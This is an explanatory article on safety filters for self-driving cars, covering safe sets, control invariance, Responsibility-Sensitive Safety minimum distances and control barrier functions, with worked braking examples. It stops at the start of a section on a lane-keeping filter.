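# Safe sets and constraint-based control in autonomous driving

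## What a safe set is and how it limits steering and braking

Many times a second, a self-driving car measures its surroundings, works out what is near it, chooses a command for the steering, brakes and motor, and carries that command out. In constraint-based control, a separate piece of software called the safety filter checks each command before the car carries it out. The filter lets the command through only if the car will remain in a state from which it can still avoid a collision. A state is a handful of numbers, such as the car's position, speed and heading and its distances to the things around it. The safe set is the collection of all states from which the car can avoid a collision, under stated assumptions.

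Military aviation already relies on the same division of labour. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which had not intervened until then, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

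### One control cycle

In a car, the cycle begins with raw measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Perception software, today largely based on neural networks, turns these measurements into semantic features, such as a parked car 40 m ahead, a lane boundary, a stretch of free road, a wet surface or the visibility distance in fog. The safety layer uses these features and the car's own speed to compute the current safe set. It then derives the admissible actions, which are the steering, braking and acceleration commands that keep the car inside the set from where it is now.

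The nominal controller, which may be a conventional planner, a learned model or a human, handles ordinary driving. It sends its command to the filter, which passes an admissible command unchanged and replaces any other, usually with the closest admissible command. The actuators apply the result, the car moves, and the sensors measure again.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main reason to keep the filter separate from the nominal controller is that a proof about the filter then holds whatever the controller does. The proof does not get harder as the driving software grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after every software update. The same filter design can also work with very different drivers. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies one to the commands of an arbitrary control algorithm in a racing car, while *Safety with Agency*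 (2025) applies one to a human racing driver's commands and aims to change them as little as possible.

### The stopped obstacle

Take a car that travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards an obstacle standing still in its lane, and suppose that its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². It comes to rest after 15/6 = 2.5 seconds. Its average speed over that time is 7.5 m/s, so it covers 18.75 m. In general a car at speed v with maximum deceleration b covers v²/(2b) before it stops, and the safe set for this obstacle contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which

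d ≥ v²/(2b).

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives the same boundary for a robot driving at a wall. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needs 75 m to stop from 30 m/s, four times what it needs from 15 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues use a more extreme case, a car two feet (0.6 m) from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but with the brakes assumed here it would need about 167 m to stop.

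The filter uses the inequality to limit acceleration and braking by predicting the car's state one cycle ahead. If the filter runs ten times a second, it computes the speed and distance a tenth of a second later for each acceleration the car can carry out, then checks whether they still satisfy the inequality. The table shows the results for a car at 15 m/s whose nominal controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s².

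| Distance to the obstacle | Highest admissible acceleration | Command that reaches the car |
|---|---|---|
| 21 m | +2.9 m/s² | +2 m/s², unchanged |
| 20.5 m | +1.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| 20 m | −1.0 m/s² | −1.0 m/s², light braking |
| 18.75 m | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s², full braking |
| 18 m | none | full braking, and an impact at 3 m/s |

The filter goes from leaving the request unchanged to braking fully within 2.25 m, about 0.15 seconds of driving. Passengers would feel that as a jolt. Many filters therefore use control barrier functions, which limit how fast the car may approach the boundary of the safe set, so that correction starts earlier.

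The same calculation applies to sideways motion. A car that drifts towards the lane edge at 1 m/s, with steering that can produce 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m to stop the drift, and the filter rules out steering commands that would leave less room than this. Steering can also enlarge the safe set. With 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the car shifts 2 m to the side in about 0.8 seconds while travelling about 12 m forward, so a swerve may avoid an obstacle that is too close to brake for. But the swerve is only safe if the neighbouring lane is empty, the car must straighten out afterwards, and braking and turning share the tyres' limited grip. A filter that uses only braking avoids these complications, but its safe set excludes states from which only a swerve would prevent a collision.

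Other semantic features change the inputs to the same formula. If the perception system detects a wet road and the safety layer lowers b to 4 m/s², the required distance at 15 m/s grows from 18.75 m to about 28 m. In fog, the layer can place a hypothetical stationary obstacle just beyond the limit of sight. With 20 m of visibility and the dry-road value of b, the car must then stay below about 15.5 m/s.

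### Why the set must be control invariant

A simpler filter would forbid only commands that cause a collision in the next instant. If the car is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 15 m/s, this filter would forbid nothing, because the car will still be more than 8 m away a tenth of a second later whatever it does. But even if the car brakes fully from that point, it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that violate no constraint now can lead to states where failure is unavoidable. Derajić calls these states by their established name, inevitable collision states. The safe set must exclude them, even though they are collision-free.

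A set of states S is control invariant if, for every state x in S, the car can carry out at least one command u that keeps its next state in S. By induction, a car that starts in S and receives such a command in every cycle never leaves S, and if S contains no collision states, the car never collides.

The braking example passes this test. The spare distance is h = d − v²/(2b). Under full braking, d and the stopping distance v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant. A car with no spare distance can therefore hold h at zero by braking fully, and it comes to rest just short of contact. Any real design would add a buffer. The larger set "d is positive" fails the test because no command can keep d positive for a fast car near the obstacle.

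Many different sets are control invariant, and some are useless for driving. For example, if nothing else moves, the states in which the car stands still form such a set, but a car kept in it never goes anywhere. Designers want the largest control invariant set, because a larger set means fewer interventions. Hobbs and colleagues call it the viability kernel, and Derajić calls it the maximal safe set. For one car and one wall, a line of algebra is enough to find it. For realistic vehicles, the standard numerical method divides the space of states into a grid. Derajić puts the method's practical limit at roughly five or six state variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes even for small problems. A car in traffic needs a new set several times a second, so the systems in use approximate it. A sound approximation gives a set that is too small rather than too large, which in practice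 makes the car brake more often than it must.

One widely used approximation starts from a fallback manoeuvre, a prepared action that must always remain available, usually braking to a stop in lane. The software simulates this manoeuvre from the state in question. If the simulated car touches nothing and stops in an acceptable place, the state counts as safe. The software therefore calculates one future instead of searching all possible ones. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) points out that the car may never perform the fallback. The manoeuvre defines the invariant set, within which the filter can pick gentler corrections. What counts as a safe end depends on the machine. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a walking robot frozen in mid-stride may fall over, whereas a car can usually stand still. A stationary car can still be unsafe if it has stopped in the wrong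 place.

### What the class of an object changes

The class that perception assigns to an obstacle can change the safe set even if distance and speed stay the same. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) would tag a plastic bag 20 m ahead as passable, meaning that the car can drive over it, so the constraint disappears. A parked car is impassable, and the limit of 18.75 m applies. For a child, the designers must also assume some movement. If they allow for 2 m/s in any direction, the child can come 5 m closer during the 2.5 seconds in which the car brakes, and the required distance rises to 23.75 m. At 20 m, the car can therefore accelerate, must brake lightly, or is already outside its safe set, depending on whether perception classifies the object as a bag, a parked car or a child.

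The safe set must also account for how other road users might move. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes the largest control invariant set as the winning positions in a game between the controller and a disturbance. A state belongs to the set only if the controller can keep the car safe whatever the disturbance does within its allowed limits. The child's speed of 2 m/s is one such limit. Raising it covers faster children but leaves fewer states in which the car may drive at a useful speed.

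The safe set depends on how perception classifies obstacles. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) separates them by whether a collision would be likely to injure someone and by whether erratic movement, such as an animal's, is to be expected. The first distinction affects the clearance and the second affects the assumed motion. However, *CRA* (2026) observes that geometric safety filters usually do not distinguish objects by their meaning or physical risk. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, tested a navigation system that adjusts its filter according to camera images. With the geometry held fixed, the system left 0.405 m more room around a human than around a benign object, while the filter that used geometry alone left the same room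 around both.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) argues that classification is valuable for completing a journey but unnecessary for basic collision avoidance. A car that treats every detected object as solid will still try to avoid a parked car that it has mistaken for a bag. This is a strong argument, since a wrong class is most dangerous when it removes a constraint. However, braking or swerving for a harmless object can cause a collision with other traffic. *Autonomous driving challenge* (2016) illustrates this by contrasting an empty plastic container bouncing along a road with a heavy object falling from the vehicle in front. Treating everything as solid also doesn't determine how far an object may move before the car has stopped. A cautious compromise would let the class increase the required distance freely but reduce it only on very good evidence.

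### Six assumptions

The claim that the car never leaves its safe set depends on six assumptions. The stopped obstacle shows what happens when each one fails.

1. The vehicle model is correct. If the filter counts on 6 m/s² and the road allows only 4, a car that starts braking at 18.75 m hits the obstacle at almost 9 m/s.

2. Perception is accurate. If every reported distance is 2 m too long, a filter that waits until the last admissible moment starts full braking 2 m too late, and the car hits the obstacle at almost 5 m/s, even though the filter did everything right with the numbers it had. An object that perception misses altogether imposes no limit whatsoever.

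3. Other road users behave within stated bounds. A "parked" car that rolls backwards at 1 m/s uses up 2.5 m while the approaching car brakes, and a standing-obstacle formula has no room for that.

4. The car starts in a safe state. Control invariance only says that a car inside the set can stay inside. Switching the filter on at 10 m and 15 m/s is too late.

5. An admissible action always exists. This can fail even when each separate constraint is sound. The gap ahead may require hard braking while a limit on the gap to a lorry close behind forbids it, and the two sets of permitted commands then have nothing in common.

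6. The computation finishes in time. At 15 m/s, half a second of delay adds 7.5 m to the required 18.75 m.

Gao and colleagues give much the same conditions for filters based on barrier functions: an initially safe state, valid dynamics, feasible controls, consistent timing, and fresh state estimates whose uncertainty bounds have some justification. They add a fallback for cycles in which the optimisation finds no solution. The conditions also interact. For instance, a late perception result is inaccurate by the time the filter uses it, and a computer fault can disable both the driving software and the filter if they run on the same hardware.

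### Why every proof is conditional

A proof of safety for such a system shows that the car does not collide if certain assumptions hold, and mathematics cannot remove that condition. David Manheim's forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends such conditional guarantees against critics who doubt that proofs can be useful in the physical world. He concedes that nobody will formally verify that Newtonian physics is correct, but writes that one can verify that, if it is correct, the car will not crash in some situation.

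Manheim builds his safety case in layers. The bottom layer is a small operating-system core with machine-checkable properties, including a hard limit on how long a computation can take. The next layer is sensors with known failure rates, which provide probabilities rather than proofs. The top layer is a definition of safe driving, for which he uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of minimum distances and required responses. The neural network that drives the car remains unproven, but simple, provable code between the network and the car restricts what the network can output. Manheim says this only keeps the network inside a safe box and does not make it a safe driver.

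He later edited the post to list exceptions: pedestrians who jump into the road away from a crossing, illegal acts by others, lightning and meteors. These exceptions weaken the guarantee from "no crashes" to something like "no crashes that this car causes, except with some low probability". Most people would take "provable" to mean something stronger, but a car cannot guarantee much more because another driver can ram it at will.

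The argument is weakest for the sensors, because the neural network that interprets the camera's images makes errors that depend on light, weather and unfamiliar objects. Fog that spoils one image will spoil the next hundred too, so failure rates can't be multiplied as they would be for independent parts. Manheim calls estimating engineering reliability a solved problem, other complications aside, which is fair for the failure rate of camera hardware but not for the network. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, the roboticist Luca Carlone says that the control module makes decisions based on perception results and "there's no guarantee that those results are correct."

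The same article describes a partial remedy from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, which proves safety as long as perception errors stay within a stated limit. A driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. Similarly, a car whose distance reading is off by at most 2 m can keep a distance of 20.75 m instead of 18.75 m. The proof still assumes that perception is accurate to within 2 m. Engineers can measure that accuracy, but the evidence for the assumption is statistical.

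Conditional guarantees are still useful. Engineers can use the assumptions to decide what to measure before a car goes on the road and what to monitor while it drives. If the proof is valid and the software implements it faithfully, a collision means that at least one assumption was false, so investigators have a short list to check.

### Open-loop and closed-loop simulation

Much of the evidence on whether the assumptions hold comes from simulation. An open-loop test feeds a recorded drive to the driving software and scores the commands or path it proposes. These proposals do not change the recording, so the test cannot capture how errors accumulate, as Gao and colleagues note of tests on logged data.

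In a closed-loop simulation, each command moves the simulated car, which changes what its sensors detect in the next cycle. Testing a safety filter requires a closed loop because each correction changes the state from which the filter computes the next one.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator for urban driving. It draws streets, vehicles, pedestrians and weather with computer graphics, so researchers can stage situations too dangerous for a real road. Its current version runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 5.8, and CARLA can now also produce images with NuRec, Nvidia's software for reconstructing real scenes.

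AlpaSim, Nvidia's open-source simulator, uses recorded drives that NuRec turns into three-dimensional scenes, in which the simulated car can depart from the recorded path. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) reports more than 900 such scenarios as of March 2026. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), AlpaSim runs the camera images, driving software and physics as separate services, so a research team can replace one without changing the others.

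## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: minimum distances as limits on control

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) extends the stopping-distance calculation from a fixed wall to a moving car ahead, whose driver may brake at any moment or make a mistake. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Manheim uses their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as his definition of safe driving.

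### From "no collision" to "no collision caused by this car"

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it later. No action in traffic meets that standard. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, has nowhere to go if a neighbour swerves into it. It could have avoided the danger only by keeping off such roads, which the paper compares to staying in the parking lot.

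"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" also rejects the common practice of using miles driven as evidence of safety. The paper estimates that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and it calls for machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the paper argues that any change to the planning software would restart the count. That claim is debatable, since a small change hardly makes all earlier evidence worthless, but a test fleet could not drive 30 billion miles even once.

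They therefore changed the claim they wanted to prove. Tort law imposes a duty of care, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who had to prepare for everything physically possible could not drive at all, so the duty lets drivers make reasonable assumptions about one another. RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers. A car that follows it should never cause a collision and should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The authors start from five everyday rules:

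1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you.
4. Take care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

Under RSS, a road user who breaks the prescribed response to a dangerous situation is responsible for the accident that follows. The computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) that this has commercial appeal, because unclear liability was holding companies back and a manufacturer whose car kept to the rules could argue that it was not to blame. That is also a reason for caution, because a company wrote the rules by which others might judge its own cars. RSS's developers respond that regulators should set the numbers.

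### The distance behind another car

Suppose that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind needs some time to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating until then. After that it brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision, from the front bumper of one car to the rear bumper of the other, is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

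Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the first term is the 10 m that the rear car covers in half a second at its original speed. The second adds 0.25 m for its acceleration during that time. The third is its braking distance from the resulting 21 m/s, 21²/8 = 55.1 m. The last subtracts the 25 m that the front car covers before it stops, since the rear car can use that road too. The total is 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s. If the front car is stationary and the rear car responds instantly, only v_r²/(2b) remains, which is the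 formula for the stopped obstacle.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values, as the table shows. Each row changes one value and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time 0.83 s | 50.9 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
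| Own braking at least 2 m/s² | 95.5 m |

The fourth row treats every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow under this extreme assumption. The car's own braking matters most. Halving it doubles the third term from 55.1 m to 110.3 m and leaves the other terms unchanged. The value of b depends partly on comfort, because Hasuo describes it as the hardest comfortable braking, well short of an emergency stop.

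The formula compares only the positions at which the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. The gap shrinks only while the rear car is faster. Because b is assumed to be smaller than B, the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so once it is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or when the rear car has stopped, and it is enough to check those two moments.

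Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined cases where the rear car has better brakes. If b is 8 and B is 4 in the example above, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car would gain almost 1.9 m on the front car before their speeds matched, so two cars driving bumper to bumper would collide, even though their calculated stopping positions put the rear car behind the front one. The paper added a second formula for such cases.

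### Sideways motion

Under the sideways rule, the gap between two neighbouring cars is safe if a small margin would remain after both accelerated towards each other throughout the response time and then braked until neither was moving sideways. The margin is necessary because cars always wander a little in their lanes. If two cars start with no sideways speed, could accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² for half a second and can brake sideways at the same rate, each may move 0.25 m, so they need 0.5 m between them plus the margin.

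Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The distance that became unsafe last determines what the cars must do. Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise, which is harmless as long as the sideways distance is safe. If one of them drifts toward the other, it must stop drifting, and the other does not have to brake. If one car catches up with another in the same lane, the car behind must brake.

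RSS defines a cut-in as reckless when the driver moves into a lane with less than the minimum distance to the car behind. That driver has broken the sideways rule and is responsible for the result. A driver may move over when the distance is at least the minimum, even if the car behind then has to adjust its speed.

### The proper response and why local checks are enough

When the distance between two cars becomes unsafe, the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped until then. The front car must never brake harder than *B*.

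A safety filter can apply this rule directly. In the example, it does not constrain the nominal controller as long as the gap is above 40.4 m. Below that, it caps acceleration at +2 m/s² for half a second and then at −4 m/s², so the nominal controller may brake harder than the rule requires but not more gently.

The argument that this protects the car for the whole journey works by induction. Before two cars can collide, the distance between them must become unsafe. At that instant it still equals the minimum, which is just enough for the rear car to stop in time if the front car brakes no harder than B. The response therefore ends without a collision, either at a safe distance or with the rear car at a standstill. When the rear car next drives off, the distance is safe and the same reasoning applies. The software only has to compare the current distance with a minimum it calculates from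 the current speeds, so it never has to predict the whole journey.

The gap may fall below the minimum during the response time, before the car begins to brake, so the set of states with a safe distance is not control invariant by itself. Hasuo therefore defines a car as compliant if, at every moment, either the distance condition holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the condition held.

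In heavier traffic, the car checks each neighbouring vehicle separately. Each check sets a limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all of them, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours. This works only if the car's duties are chosen so that they don't conflict. A duty to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake, so Responsibility-Sensitive Safety omits it. As a result, the distance rule doesn't protect the car from being hit from behind.

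The fifth rule covers part of that gap. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre that avoids the collision and respects its duties to everyone else. The calculation assumes that the other driver carries on as before, so it is a best effort and not a guarantee. The full guarantee, a proven result called "utopia" in the RSS paper, is that no collisions happen if all road users follow the rules.

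Each such proof applies to one type of situation, such as two cars in one lane. Hasuo warned in 2022 that the number of situations is huge, that no comprehensive set of rules existed, and that the existing proofs were handwritten and not computer-checked. He recommends using RSS as a switch that hands control from a complex driving system to a simple braking controller when a distance condition is about to fail. In situations without a rule, the complex system stays in control on a best-effort basis.

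### Junctions and blocked views

At junctions, RSS gives one route priority over the other, and a green light is a form of priority. A car with priority may assume that others will stop if they still can. But if another car is already stuck in the junction, the approaching car must brake if it has enough distance, even on a green light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat pedestrians similarly, with smaller numbers. A half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s² mean that cars must be able to stay 50 cm away from someone standing on a residential street.

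Where something blocks its view, the car must assume that a road user could be anywhere in the hidden area, moving at any speed up to a reasonable limit. RSS makes an exception for motorways, where the car may assume that the vehicle in front is itself keeping a safe distance. Without this exception, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay its full stopping distance of 45 m behind the vehicle in front, in case that vehicle was hiding a stationary car, and drivers commonly leave much less.

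Suppose that this vehicle has not done so and swerves aside at the last moment. The follower may then hit the stationary car at motorway speed, even though it obeyed every rule. The vehicle that swerved broke a rule but was not involved in the collision, and the RSS paper concedes that it is unclear whom to blame. Koopman and colleagues list the same manoeuvre among the events that can defeat the guarantee.

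### The "semantic" language

RSS limits the car's actions but does not choose them. To choose them, the RSS paper proposes a language modelled on the way people teach driving. An instructor tells a learner to follow the car ahead or overtake it, without specifying metres and accelerations. In this language, an action is a goal: a position in a lane, a place in front of or behind a particular car, a target speed, or a speed at a particular point, such as zero at a stop line. Together with a few choices of timing and aggressiveness, these goals give about 10,000 possible actions, each of which may cover some ten seconds of driving. If a planner instead chose from 100 combinations of acceleration and steering at every step, there would be ten billion possible sequences after five steps.

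The RSS paper also describes positions in semantic terms, by how far along a lane an object is and how far it is from the lane's centre, measured in lane widths. Suppose a stationary vehicle is 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. An error of 5 m along the road is only about 3% of the distance. But a sideways error of 5 m may determine whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's lane, where the car must brake at 3 m/s² from now on, or at the roadside, where it need not brake. A safety layer that relies on lanes therefore needs accuracy in these semantic terms more than in metres from the bumper. The distance rules use the reported positions as if they were correct, though other researchers have extended RSS to uncertain perception.

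### When the road does not match the numbers

The most practical objection to RSS, raised by Koopman and colleagues, is that neither b nor B is a fixed property of a car. Braking depends on the grip between tyres and road, the slope, and whether the brakes are worn, wet or overheated. It is also weaker in bends, because a tyre that is helping to turn the car has less grip left for slowing it. The car ahead may be able to brake harder than expected because its driver has fitted better tyres.

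The minimum distance increases even when both cars lose the same amount of braking. If a downhill slope reduces each car's braking by 1 m/s² in the earlier example, the minimum distance rises from 40.4 m to about 55 m. A loss that affects only the follower is worse. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that brakes hard on cleared tyre tracks in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. If the ice halves only the follower's braking, the follower needs 95.5 m, as in the table.

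They also calculated minimum distances for two cars at 25 m/s over a wide range of braking abilities, and the results range from 1.4 m to 727 m. If both cars have good brakes and good grip, the follower needs about 40 m, but if only the follower is on ice, it needs almost 700 m. A fixed setting for dry roads would therefore lead to collisions on ice, and a fixed setting for ice would leave gaps of more than half a kilometre on dry roads. In some situations, no setting is enough. In one of their examples, two cars slide into an icy valley, and the one in front slides up the far side and back down into the other.

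As a remedy, the paper proposes dividing the conditions in which the car may drive into many small segments, such as flat dry motorway at a certain speed or steep road with ice. Each segment has its own limits and its own proof. The car chooses a segment from the weather, the map and what it observes, and it can be cautious in advance, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. All the uncertainty then lies in that choice. If the car chooses wrongly, its proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the conditions it is driving in. The paper leaves the mathematics of choosing to future work. Intel funded the study and employed one of its authors, Jack Weast, so it was not a hostile critique.

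Others adapt the parameters themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested separate values for wet roads, ice and snow. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) surveys several later versions. Some researchers derived values from recorded motorway traffic. Another group replaced the worst-case acceleration during the response time with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, which shortens the gap. A further proposal adds distance to compensate for human error. More recently, researchers have used a vision-language model to set the parameters.

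These replies make RSS more usable, but they do not remove the objection, because a car often has to brake to find out how much grip the road has. An adaptive system therefore needs good evidence before it shortens a gap, as it does with object classes.

### The open-source library

Intel published the rules as a C++ library, *ad-rss-lib*, that other developers can build into their own systems. The library has supported Python since version 1.6 and has an add-on for road maps. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel’s Framework for Automated Vehicle Safety Standard Gaining Global Acceptance* (2019), the Chinese technology company Baidu announced the first open-source implementation of RSS in January 2019, within its automated driving platform, Apollo.

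The library's connection to the CARLA simulator is structured as a safety filter. According to CARLA's *RSS Sensor* documentation, one component uses the library to identify the relevant situations, check the distances and work out the proper response. It passes the resulting acceleration limits to a second component, the restrictor, which applies them to the vehicle's command if the user chooses. Researchers can also use the checks only for monitoring. The documentation advises turning off the results display during automated evaluations, because drawing it can delay the response. Users must build the RSS part separately because its licence conflicts with that of the rest of the simulator.

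Lin and colleagues note that this work on CARLA and Apollo covered only the minimum longitudinal and lateral distances. They built these distances into a planner for merging and emergency avoidance and tested it in MATLAB/Simulink simulations. Merging took 73.5% less time and 53.0% less road than with the comparison approach, which suggests that RSS need not make a car overly cautious. But the planner also used a new method of generating paths and, in some cases, radio communication between cars, so the gain can't be attributed to the distance rules alone. Merging time and road length also don't measure how often the rules prevent collisions.

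### Standards and products in 2026

RSS influenced standards most through the engineering association IEEE. Weast chaired the project that became IEEE standard 2846. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* reports that the project began under the title of a formal model for decision making in automated vehicles. The standard that IEEE published in April 2022 is more modest. For each of a set of traffic situations, it lists which aspects of other road users' behaviour a developer must make assumptions about, such as the hardest braking of a car ahead or the longest response time of a car behind, but it does not prescribe the RSS formula.

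Choosing the values is difficult. A presentation by IEEE (2022) lists pedestrian speeds from earlier studies, ranging from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across the road, which is roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. Regulators had settled very little by then. The presentation cites two precedents: a German rule that allows the assumption that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

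IEEE (2026) reports that a guide to applying the standard appeared in 2025 and an amendment covering more situations and road users in May 2026. The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Nvidia, Zoox and Aurora, but not Mobileye or Intel, so the work of writing down reasonable assumptions now continues without the idea's inventors. According to the scope statement on IEEE's *WG* page, the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

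In 2020, Mobileye presented RSS as the driving policy of its self-driving system, alongside two independent perception systems. In August 2026, the company still listed RSS among its technologies in the *AV Safety* section of its website, next to products ranging from driver assistance to the driverless system Mobileye Drive, but this listing is weak evidence of how the rules work in any particular car.

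A recent certificate does not settle that either. Mobileye (2026) announced that in March the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD had recommended Mobileye's safety management system for driverless vehicles under an EU regulation, after a year-long review. The auditors examined the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities. The announcement does not mention RSS, and approving a company's safety management does not test its distance formula.

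## Control barrier functions that correct steering and braking

A control barrier function (CBF) starts correcting earlier than the simple filter for the stopped obstacle, because it limits how fast the car may use up its spare room.

### The condition and the optimisation

A CBF is a function h of the car's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. At every state in the set, the car must have at least one available command for which

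dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If h falls as fast as the condition allows, it shrinks exponentially, as h₀·e^(−γt), and never reaches zero. A car that starts inside the set and always obeys the condition therefore stays inside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, contrast this with an older condition under which h could never decrease. That older rule would stop a car from approaching an obstacle even from 200 m away.

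For the stopped obstacle, h is the spare distance d − v²/(2b). The distance d shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

At 15 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, with b = 6 m/s², the spare distance is 30 − 18.75 = 11.25 m. With γ = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is 6 × (11.25/15 − 1) = −1.5 m/s². The car must therefore brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder, even though it could still stop with more than 11 m to spare. The table shows how γ changes the limit at 15 m/s.

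| γ (per second) | Distance at which the car may no longer accelerate | Limit at 30 m | Limit at 22 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.75 m | −3.75 m/s² | −5.35 m/s² |
| 1 | 33.75 m | −1.5 m/s² | −4.7 m/s² |
| 2 | 26.25 m | +3.0 m/s² | −3.4 m/s² |
| 10 | 20.25 m | none in practice | +7.0 m/s² |

The last row nearly reproduces the simple filter, which allows h to fall to zero in one 0.1-second cycle. With γ = 10, a car that follows the limit exactly is braking at more than 5 m/s² within 0.2 seconds of the first correction. With γ = 1, braking builds up over almost three seconds and peaks at about 4.9 m/s². The safe set is the same for every γ, but the drawback of a small γ is that the car slows down earlier and leaves some of the available road unused.

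In each cycle, the filter finds the closest admissible command by solving a small optimisation problem whose constraints are the CBF condition and the limits of the brakes and motor. If acceleration is the only variable, the solution is the smaller of the requested value and the limit. For example, if the nominal controller requests +2 m/s² at 30 m, where the limit is −1.5 m/s², the car gets −1.5 m/s². With steering as well, each command is a point in a plane whose axes are acceleration and steering. Each obstacle or lane edge rules out the commands on one side of a straight line, and the filter picks the nearest point that remains. This problem is called a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. Ames and colleagues cite controllers of this type that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on walking robots and scale-model cars.

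The weights in the squared distance determine whether the filter corrects mainly by braking or by steering. Some variants add a margin for measurement error, and others build the optimisation into a neural network.

### Adaptive cruise control

The early driving application was adaptive cruise control, which Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada presented in a 2014 conference paper. The later paper by Ames and colleagues extends it to cases where the car ahead varies its speed. The controlled car should travel at 22 m/s but must always stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The optimisation treats the gap as a hard constraint and the speed as a soft goal, which it may miss with a penalty.

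In the first simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind another travelling at 10 m/s. The controller kept the required gap, but it accelerated and braked harder than is comfortable because the optimisation did not limit the force at the wheels. Adding only a force limit could have left the optimisation without a solution, so the researchers rebuilt h around a braking limit of a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 m/s². The new h is the current gap minus the largest sum of lost distance and required headway that could occur while both cars brake to a stop. This is close to the RSS calculation with a response time of zero. With the new h, the car began braking earlier, kept the required gap and stayed within the force limit throughout.

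### A lane-keeping filter in a real car

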